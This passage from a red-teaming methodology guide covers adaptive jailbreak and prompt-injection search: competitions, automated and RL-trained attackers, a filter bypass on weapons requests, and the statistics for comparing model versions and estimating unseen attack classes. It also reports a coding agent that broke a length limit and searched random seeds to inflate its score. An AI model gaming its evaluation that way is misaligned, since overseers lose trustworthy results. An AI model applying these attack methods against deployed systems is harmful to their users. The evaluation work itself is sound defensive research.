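Their data support them better than the principle does. Where the search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, so most of these attacks needed far fewer than 800. Inside knowledge also helped less than one might expect. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON's hidden check 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the check worked, and 95% when the attacker did. I would still want the number of tries reported beside every success rate, since a limit on tries that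 is useless against a 13-try attack might stop one that needs 110.

 

The study left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because most of these attacks could not have worked against them. Other evidence favours defences outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, applied to each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But code can detect a known secret far more easily than bad financial advice, so the result may not extend to other harms.

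### Five ways to search

The ratings in this table are rough, and a team with money will combine several methods.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Variety | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Days or weeks of skilled work | Slow, but with few wasted tries | High, within the team's experience | Attacks that take thousands of tries |
| Public competition | Prizes, hosting and judging | Slow to organise, then fast | Highest | Whatever the scoring discourages |
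| Automated search | Charges for models and computing | Hours | Moderate | Goals and routes that nobody gave it |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | High for training, then low | Fast once trained | Often low | Targets it never beats in training |
| Agents that devise attack algorithms | Computing time for many experiments | Many experiments without supervision | Mostly new mixtures of old methods | Models with private weights |

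#### People

Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted more than 500 competitors. Together, they broke all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the crowd because the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

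Competitors look for the attacks that the rules reward. This competition gave higher scores to shorter attacks, which the organisers hoped would encourage new ideas, but the rule also gave competitors a reason to ignore attacks that depend on length, such as the many-shot jailbreak. Still, few other methods match the breadth of a competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that produced a working attack on every model entered.

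Automated attackers have since caught up with people on some tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested automated attackers against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 competition. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the average human success rate with a single untested attack, and GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, did much better than the humans. The researchers add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The competition's designers had also already chosen where to attack, which is often the harder part.

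#### Automated search

Google DeepMind (2025) says it automates its attacks partly because models are updated quickly and searching by hand is slow. Letting a program adapt its attack can raise the success rate considerably, even in a short conversation. In 21 scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacker models succeeded at most 1% of the time with their first message, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds to adjust.

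Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many different attacks as the best of them alone. A tester with more computing available should therefore consider adding a second attacker model before running the first one longer.

Programs also exploit mistakes in the scoring. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing a real weakness in the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

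#### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, with about as much computing as it used for the same stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Few other organisations could afford that much. A smaller team can train a small attacker, but it will have a narrower range of attacks.

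Such attackers often settle on one trick. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent methods counter this by rewarding different wording, which doesn't guarantee different ideas. Wallace and colleagues saw the same repetition when they trained against a single target model. Training against many at once helped, because an attack that beat one model often failed on another.

#### Agents that devise attack algorithms

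In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code write programs that search for attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published search methods and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, ran it, read the result and tried again, about 100 times.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that works as a filter. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method got 80% of these requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Another test, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, only required making the model print a fixed word. Methods that an agent had developed on three unrelated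 models succeeded every time, while the best existing method, after careful tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

The agents mostly combined and tuned known methods, and they did much worse without the library. They also cheated. Late in one run, Claude broke the length limit and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. Testing on held-out requests would also show a human team that it had fooled itself.

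The paper argues that every new defence should have to survive this kind of attack. That is reasonable for open models, but outside testers can't run the methods directly on a closed model because they need access to its internal calculations.

### Brief the testers and give them access

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Keeping defences secret makes the test easier to pass, and the details may leak later. Red-teamers can still record which attacks depended on inside information, so that readers can judge how soon an outsider might find them.

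Testers should have access to the system as deployed, including its tools. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran three multi-turn jailbreak methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, with and without simulated tools. With tools, one method's success rate rose from 51% to 56%, while the others fell from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%. Even the method that improved failed on 32 requests where it had succeeded without tools, while succeeding on 42 where it had failed. A text-only test would have given the wrong list of weaknesses for the agent.

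Testers can search for attacks more effectively when they see more of how the target model works. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash read the reasoning of the model it was attacking, its success rate against another copy of itself rose from 27% to 39%. A company that hides this reasoning from users can still show it to testers, then check whether the finished attacks work without access to it.

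Testers also need somewhere safe to practise. OpenAI let GPT-Red develop attacks on a simulation of the AI agent that ran its office vending machine. The finished attacks then worked on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A bank would use test accounts for both the practice and the final attacks.

Before testing starts, the team should write down its targets, what the attackers know and what it will measure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes four measures for defences that restrict an agent's actions: successful attacks, useful work still done, requests for the user's approval, and added running costs. Approval requests are easy to forget, but they matter because people who are asked constantly will learn to click yes.

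### Start from old attacks, from nothing, or both

Some attackers can't start from nothing. Reinforcement learning typically compares a group of *K* attempts at the same task and learns only when some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group teaches the attacker anything is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

With eight attempts per group, 57% of groups are useful when the success rate is 10%, but fewer than one in 1,000 are useful when the success rate is one in 10,000.

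Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, met this problem when they trained a small open model to attack GPT-5.6. Training directly against the Luna and Terra versions produced no successes. They then trained the attacker on the weaker GPT-5-nano, followed by Luna and then Terra. Within ten attempts, it broke 93.8% of test cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. When they skipped Luna, the attacker broke only 1.6% of cases on Terra, so each step had to be small enough for it to succeed occasionally.

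These rates are far above the 4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6. The scenarios differ, and the models may too, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the gap is a reason to test with attackers other than the developer's own. The attacker behind the higher rates also broke 47.3% of cases on the newer GPT-6 Luna without further training, which makes it a useful starting point for testing the next update.

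Old strategies matter less to a capable attacker. Kurakin and colleagues tested their swarm with a collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, and with an empty collection. The table shows the share of scenarios broken on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries.

| Collection of strategies | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Empty throughout | 9% | 65% |
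| Filled beforehand, then frozen | 27% | 66% |
| Empty at first, updated after each success | 39% | 95% |

Old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger one's. Both attackers did best when they could learn from their successes on the new target. The experiment didn't include a collection of strategies that was both filled beforehand and updated during testing, which most testers would want to use.

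In a human team, one tester can adapt the archive of old attacks while another, who hasn't seen it, starts by examining the new version. If that version adds a new route for attacks, such as email, both may have to devise attacks from scratch.

### Decide when to stop

Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. They suspected that a search with more parallel attempts would make better use of a larger budget. The results for Gemini 4 Argon fit this, where the swarm's success rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 tries. A search may stall because of its own limits, even if the system still has weaknesses to find, so the tester should change the attacker, the method or the person before stopping.

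She can stop working on a goal early once she has an attack that works on held-out tasks and is serious enough to block the launch. More examples may help the developers understand the weakness, but they won't change the decision. If nothing works, she stops when the budget runs out and reports how far the search went.

### What fixed tests do better

A fixed test is quick to run. In Mitra's Gemma study, a replay took about eight minutes, while a fresh search took about four hours, or about 30 times as long. A company can run a fixed test every night and notice a change the next morning.

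To compare defences fairly, *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives each one the same tasks and the same limited attack, because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. Each attacked task also has a harmless version, which shows what the agent would have done without the attack. The benchmark excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, so a good score doesn't show how well a defence would resist them.

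Adaptive tests are harder to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open adaptive attacker they could reproduce for comparison, because most researchers keep their code or attacker models private to prevent misuse. If two teams report different success rates, the difference may come from the attackers rather than the systems. Fixed tests are therefore better for noticing changes, but deciding whether a system is hard to break calls for fresh attacks.

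### A ten-day exercise for the bank

Suppose the bank has two testers and ten working days to attack its updated assistant, which can now read email. They choose three attack goals: forwarding customer records, sending a scam to another customer and revealing account details. They write 20 ordinary customer tasks, use ten for development and set the other ten aside.

| Days | Testers | Automated search |
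|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair the test environment; agree goals and stopping rules | Short trial run to check the scoring |
| 2–4 | One adapts old attacks, the other starts from nothing | First attacker model, overnight |
| 5–7 | Exchange notes and work on the goals still unbroken | Second attacker model, overnight |
| 8–9 | Try the best attacks on the held-out tasks; read every success | Repeat each attack 25 times |
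| 10 | Archive the attacks and report | None |

One attacker model, given 320 tries at each of three goals on ten tasks, needs at most 9,600 runs of the assistant. At five cents a run, that costs $480, plus the cost of running the attacker model, so the two testers' salaries will probably be the larger expense. If the testers have to cut something, they should reduce the number of tries before dropping the second attacker model or the day spent reading the successful attacks.

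## Compare the versions on equal terms

After its ten-day exercise, the bank has a success rate for the new version and, from an older report, one for the previous version. The two rates may not measure the same thing, so subtracting one from the other may not give a meaningful result. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, regardless of how many patients it enrolled.

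Published comparisons of attacks have also been made on unequal terms. On Llama 2 13B, an older open model, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for the suffix search of Zou and colleagues. But the suffix search got one reply per request, while Huang's method got 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising of those for the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Huang's method is better.

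### What has to match

The test requests have to match across versions, because some subjects are harder to defend than others and some lists contain harder questions. The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published test set and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Even an identical list makes the comparison unfair if the developers trained the new version on it.

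The criterion of success has to match as well. In the Gemma study, a stricter criterion changed the apparent transfer rates far more than the home scores. Using the same judge is not enough, since a judge can make different mistakes on different versions. Suppose a share *α* of attacks really succeed. If the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be

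*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Suppose half of the attacks really succeed on each version. On the old version, the judge marks 76% of the real successes (*t*) and 16% of the failures (*f*) as successes. On the new version, those rates are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the success rate it reports rises from 46% to 60%. An update could cause such a shift just by changing how the model words its answers.

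Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. The tester should therefore label a sample of replies from each version by hand and calculate the judge's error rate separately for each.

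Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made this check in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared models from four companies for FAR.AI. They tested their automated judge against 600 hand-labelled replies. It missed 24.7% of the real successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, so its errors barely favoured either model. However, the sample contained no real successes on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the check could not measure how many successes the judge would miss on these models, which were the hardest to break.

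Access covers everything between the attacker and the weights, including filters, the system prompt, tools and settings. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, but ran the other models at high effort or above. They also limited Grok 4.5's replies to 30,000 tokens and its predecessor's to 8,192. They argue neither difference affected the ranking. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, and they failed to break the two models that used less. The shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies. Both arguments are reasonable, and readers can judge them only because the researchers published the settings.

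### How a longer search reverses a ranking

In Google DeepMind's tests with agent swarms, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash at both budgets, 150 and 320 tries. But a company that gave the old model 150 tries and the new one 320 would have reported that the attack success rate rose from 69% to 90%, and might have withdrawn a good update. The opposite mistake is probably more common, because a team with a launch date has less time to attack the new version. If the old model had been given 320 tries and the new one 150, the success rate would have seemed to fall from 94% to 66%.

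The same number of tries can represent different amounts of effort, since one try can take much more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured effort in computing operations. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes roughly 2*NL* operations. They added up the operations for the target, the judge and any attacker model, then recorded the average per request at the point when half of the requests had succeeded. This measure distinguishes a model that complies on the first try from one that complies only on the tenth, although attacks on both have a 100% success rate after ten tries.

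Their results show how much a ranking can depend on the attack. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with SafeRL, a version of it with extra safety training. Success rates are for up to ten steps, and compute is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Cost to break half, Qwen3-4B | Cost to break half, SafeRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suffix search | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |
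| PAIR (rewriting) | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety-trained version was better at resisting rewriting but much worse at resisting suffix search. A tester with only one of these attacks would have reported a clear improvement or a clear regression, depending on which one. The extra training made little difference against an attacker who uses templates, the method that takes the least effort.

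Computing operations are an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, because the total includes the work done by the target and the judge. A larger model, or one that writes longer answers, looks more robust even if the attacker sends the same messages. When the attacker uses an API, the number of queries or their price is a more useful measure.

The format of the attacks matters too. Cisco (2026) compared attack success rates for single messages and longer conversations. The difference ranged from about 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points in the opposite direction for Gemini 3 Pro. Format also mattered, though less, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which handled harmful single messages somewhat worse than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

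Where the attacks came from can also favour one version. In the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks developed on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Attacks developed on a weak old version will therefore tend to make a stronger new one look safer than it is. The fairest design is to run a fresh search for attacks on each version, of the same length, and then try both sets of attacks on both versions.

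### A paired test of 200 attacks

If the old version is still available, the tester can send every attack to both versions and compare the two outcomes for each one. For example, she might try 200 old attacks once on each version, with the same settings and judge.

| | Works on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works on old version | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Fails on old version | 6 | 134 | 140 |
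| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 52 attacks whose outcome changed. The other 148 had the same outcome on both versions, so they give no hint of which is stronger. If the two versions were equally resistant to these attacks, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

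χ² = (46 − 6)² / (46 + 6) ≈ 30.8

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. An exact calculation gives a probability of about one in 100 million that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 6. The success rate fell by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 27 points.

The advantage of pairing is clearer when the change is small. Suppose successes had fallen only from 60 to 50. If ten attacks had stopped working and none had started, the *p*-value would be 0.002, which is good evidence of a small improvement. If 40 had stopped and 30 had started, the totals would be the same, but the *p*-value would be about 0.28, which is compatible with no overall improvement.

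McNemar's test assumes that each attack is independent evidence. If 40 of the 46 attacks that stopped working were rewordings of one jailbreak, the developers may have fixed a single weakness. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their cost estimates by discounting jailbreaks that share components. A simpler option is to repeat the comparison with one attack from each family.

#### Why the six new successes matter

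The total fell by two thirds, but the six attacks that work only on the new version still need investigation. The old version blocked all six, and any one of them may be enough for an attacker to harm customers. The test also doesn't account for severity, so 46 fixed attacks that produced rude replies would count for more than six new ones that leak account details.

Some of the six apparent successes may be false alarms. The judge that Timm and colleagues used wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, the 140 attacks that failed on the old version would produce about three apparent successes on the new one even if they all failed again. The tester should read the six replies first.

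Luck could explain others, because she tried each attack only once per version. She can run each remaining attack 20 more times on both versions and leave the original tries out of the count, because she used those results to pick the attacks. If an attack works once in 20 tries on each version, its success rate probably hasn't changed. One that never works on the old version but works 15 times on the new is a safety regression, and she should look for what the regressions have in common. If they all use images, for example, the archive may contain only a few of the image attacks that now work.

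### From one try to many

The testers tried each attack once on each version, but a real attacker can usually try again. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula given earlier.

This formula helps explain CAISI's hijacking results, in which the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, so practically every attack would have succeeded. If the attempts were roughly independent, the observed 80% therefore means that the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

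Both numbers would result if the attack never worked in a fifth of cases and had a 71% chance of working on each attempt in the rest. It would then succeed 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. The real pattern was surely more complicated, but CAISI did find success rates well above the average on some tasks and well below it on others.

In general, each equal increase in *p* adds less to the chance of eventual success than the one before, so very easy cases can't make up for very hard ones. Putting the average one-try rate into the formula therefore gives only an upper limit for the many-try rate.

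Which version has the lower attack success rate can depend on how many times each request is tried. Suppose that on the old version 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, while on the new version every request has an independent 6% chance of success on each try. After one try, the expected success rate is 10% on the old version and 6% on the new one. After two tries, the old version is still at 10%, but about 11.6% of requests are expected to have succeeded at least once on the new version.

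| Tries per request | Old version | New version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 10% | 79% |

The new version looks safer than the old one after one try but much worse after 25 tries. The figure that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices, so the tester should report the one-try rate and the rate at that number of attempts.

A change in settings can have a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models while varying the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one. If an update raises the default temperature, a test with one try per request could miss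 the added risk.

Simply repeating a request can also work as an attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Testers who try a jailbreak 50 times should also try the request without it 50 times.

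### Expert time as a second measure

Success rates are not useful for comparing two versions if a skilled attacker can eventually break both almost every time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it also records how long its experts needed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

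In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". This comparison covers only two models, and the institute doesn't name them, so they may not be versions of the same product. The 10-minute figure also excludes the time other people spent discovering the public attack. Excluding that time is fair when measuring risk, since criminals can look up public attacks too, but it makes the 40-fold increase a poor measure of how much stronger the safeguards became. The experts may also have improved in the meantime, which would make the second system look weaker than it was.

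Attack times vary just as widely within a single model. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. A company could therefore report a large improvement or none, depending on which harm it timed.

| Target | Harm | Expert time |
|---|---|---:|
| Earlier of two systems | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
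| One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The 2026 figure comes from The Decoder, which reports that UK AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to the system before those changes. Citing OpenAI's system card, Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. "Within hours" is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

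FAR.AI's test of the same two generations found no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none succeeded on at least 75% of the requests for any type of harm. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target, which the institute's experts were free to use. A shared set of fixed attacks can separate weak models from strong ones, but the strong ones all score zero. Those can still be compared by how long experts take to break them.

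#### Effort in dollars

Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker with their tools would spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is at least $14,200, if such a jailbreak exists among the kinds they tried.

A set of 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then built 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The handmade combinations succeeded far more often against both models, but Grok 4.5 was still the more vulnerable, which is some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the search method.

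The dollar amounts are much less stable than the ranking of the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks, while a more detailed calculation in the technical report gives $206. The ranking stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

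The same attacks also allowed a direct comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological harm on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. For each of the other four types of harm, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. A single figure for all five types would have hidden both the improvement on biological harm and the lack of improvement on the others.

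FAR.AI's announcement adds that companies usually compare a model only with its predecessor, which can show whether the model has improved but not whether it is good enough. If the bank could buy a competitor's model instead, the tester should run the same attacks on that model too.

### Investment or capability?

UK AISI concludes that a system's robustness depends much more on its developer's effort on defences than on the model's capability. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The model that took five hours to break for one harm and 10 minutes for others is stronger evidence, because its general capability was the same throughout. Companies have built extra monitoring for biological misuse, but the institute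 notes that harms with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, so effort may not explain the whole difference in times.

The FAR.AI results fit this view, since the two strongest models came from companies that had spent more than a year improving several layers of defence. But neither organisation measured investment directly. Companies with more money can afford both more capable models and better safeguards, so the two causes are hard to separate.

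Ehghaghi and colleagues provide some evidence that an attack's success depends on the model itself. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5, all with the same kind of safety training. The success rate of suffix search fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while that of simple templates fell only from 99% to 94%. They also tested Tülu 3, an open model with published copies from each training stage, and found that more training did not reliably make attacks less successful. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of instruction training, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

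On balance, the evidence favours the institute's view, if "investment" means work on particular defences and not just more training. The tester should ask which harms the developer worked on, then measure how long an expert attack takes for one of those harms and for one the developer did not work on.

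## Estimate what the red team has not found

A tester learns little about untried attacks by comparing two versions, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. She can still estimate bounds on some of what she missed if she recorded her failed attacks as well as her successful ones.

### Draw a coverage grid

A coverage grid has one cell for each combination of attack class, harm and access route, and each cell holds the number of attempts and successes. The bank's tester has five classes, three harms and four routes, so her grid has 60 cells. The table shows invented results for one harm, sending customer records to a stranger.

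| Attack class | Typed chat | Image in chat | Email text | Image in email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 0 of 300 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Role play | 6 of 200 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 20 | Not tried |
| Cipher or odd spelling | 0 of 60 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Long run of examples | 0 of 50 | Not tried | 0 of 10 | Not tried |
| Instruction hidden from the user | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | 4 of 100 | 1 of 20 |

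The grid exposes gaps that a single success rate would hide. For example, she has never put a cipher in an email.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of record for agents. It tracks combinations of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the injected text, and marks each as confirmed, partial, failed or untested. It does not treat a failed attempt as proof of security. One AI component proposes unexplored combinations and another follows up promising ones.

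With only the follow-up component, 45.5% of tests succeeded, but they covered just 24 distinct combinations. With only the exploring component, 40.0% succeeded, but they found 81 working combinations. The two components together found 96. A team that judged its work by success rate alone would have chosen following up over exploring and missed most of the weaknesses.

A grid can't contain a class that nobody has thought of. In one of ASPIRE's successful attacks, the malicious text was in the title of a chat channel that contained no messages. A tester whose grid had a column for messages but none for titles could have filled every cell without finding this attack. She can reduce this risk by asking someone who hasn't seen the grid to attack the system, then adding rows or columns for any attacks that don't fit.

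Known techniques can also be combined in far more ways than anyone can test. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which combine into more than 100 million variants, and tested 1,500 of them.

### What 300 failures can show

The tester made 300 plain typed requests and none succeeded. Suppose the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result:

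(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

This is a 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates it by dividing three by the number of attempts, but the exact formula is better for small samples. Ten failures in ten attempts, as in two cells of the grid, are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that clean results are good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. The table gives the chance that a test finds no failures when the system fails at the stated rate.

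| True failure rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would almost certainly produce at least one failure if a model failed 1 time in 100, but would usually produce none if it failed 1 time in 1,000. A tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1 time in 10,000. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest and most serious harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

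A small upper bound can also leave room for many attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random combinations, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. Among 100 million combinations, that bound would still allow up to 300,000 working jailbreaks.

#### Count the independent attempts

The bound of 1% assumes 300 independent attempts. If the tester wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, a model that refused the first wording probably refused most of the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

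1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, her 300 attempts are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises to about 1.9%. If every rewording behaved exactly like the original, she would have only 30 attempts and a bound of nearly 10%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate.

Adaptive attacks need to be counted by campaign. If an expert sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial, because a second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed. If three such campaigns all fail, the next one could still have a 63% chance of succeeding.

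A single adaptive campaign that fails to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is not weak, if the campaign breaks weak systems much more often than strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, so one failure divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If the campaign broke 85% of strong systems instead of 10%, a failure would cut those odds by only a third.

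Testers can estimate the first of these rates by running the campaign on a system they know to be weak. After an update, they can use the old version if it is still available and has a confirmed weakness. If the campaign fails on the old version too, its failure on the new one is very little evidence that the new version is secure.

The bound also depends on how many real successes the judge misses. If the judge missed about 24% of them, as Timm and colleagues' judge did, the tester's upper bound of 1% on recorded successes would become about 1.3% on real ones.

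#### Attempts of the same kind

The bound's most important limit is that it applies only to attempts like those the tester made. In He and colleagues' experiments in AgentDojo environments, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests against agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three other automated attackers, including two published methods that had done well against older models, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. A team using only those methods would have found almost no successful attacks.

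The two figures come from different tasks. ASPIRE chose its own harmful consequences and the innocent user requests that triggered them, while the published methods worked on fixed tasks, so some of ASPIRE's targets may have been easier. The result still shows that the agents had many weaknesses that the narrower searches mostly missed.

### How many kinds of attack remain?

Once a red team has found some successful attacks, it can ask how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Ecologists face the same problem with species. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

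The chance that the next butterfly caught will be a new species is usually calculated with the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of butterflies caught. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the bank's testers have collected 400 successful attacks and sorted them into 38 classes, 12 of which appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success belongs to an unseen class is

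12 / 400 = 3%

This works because we can treat one of the 400 successes, chosen at random, as the next discovery. The chance that its class doesn't appear among the other 399 is exactly 12 in 400.

The estimate is rough because the sample is small. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites an error bound that depends only on the sample size. With 400 successes, the typical error is at most five percentage points. It is usually smaller when few classes appear only once, but the tester should still report "a few percent" rather than 3.0%.

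A 3% chance also doesn't mean that only 3% of classes are missing. Eriksson separates the question of how much anyone could discover from how much a particular search will discover. For the first, ecologists often use the Chao1 estimate, which also needs the number of classes seen exactly twice. If six of the bank's classes appear twice, the estimated minimum number of unseen classes is

12² / (2 × 6) = 12

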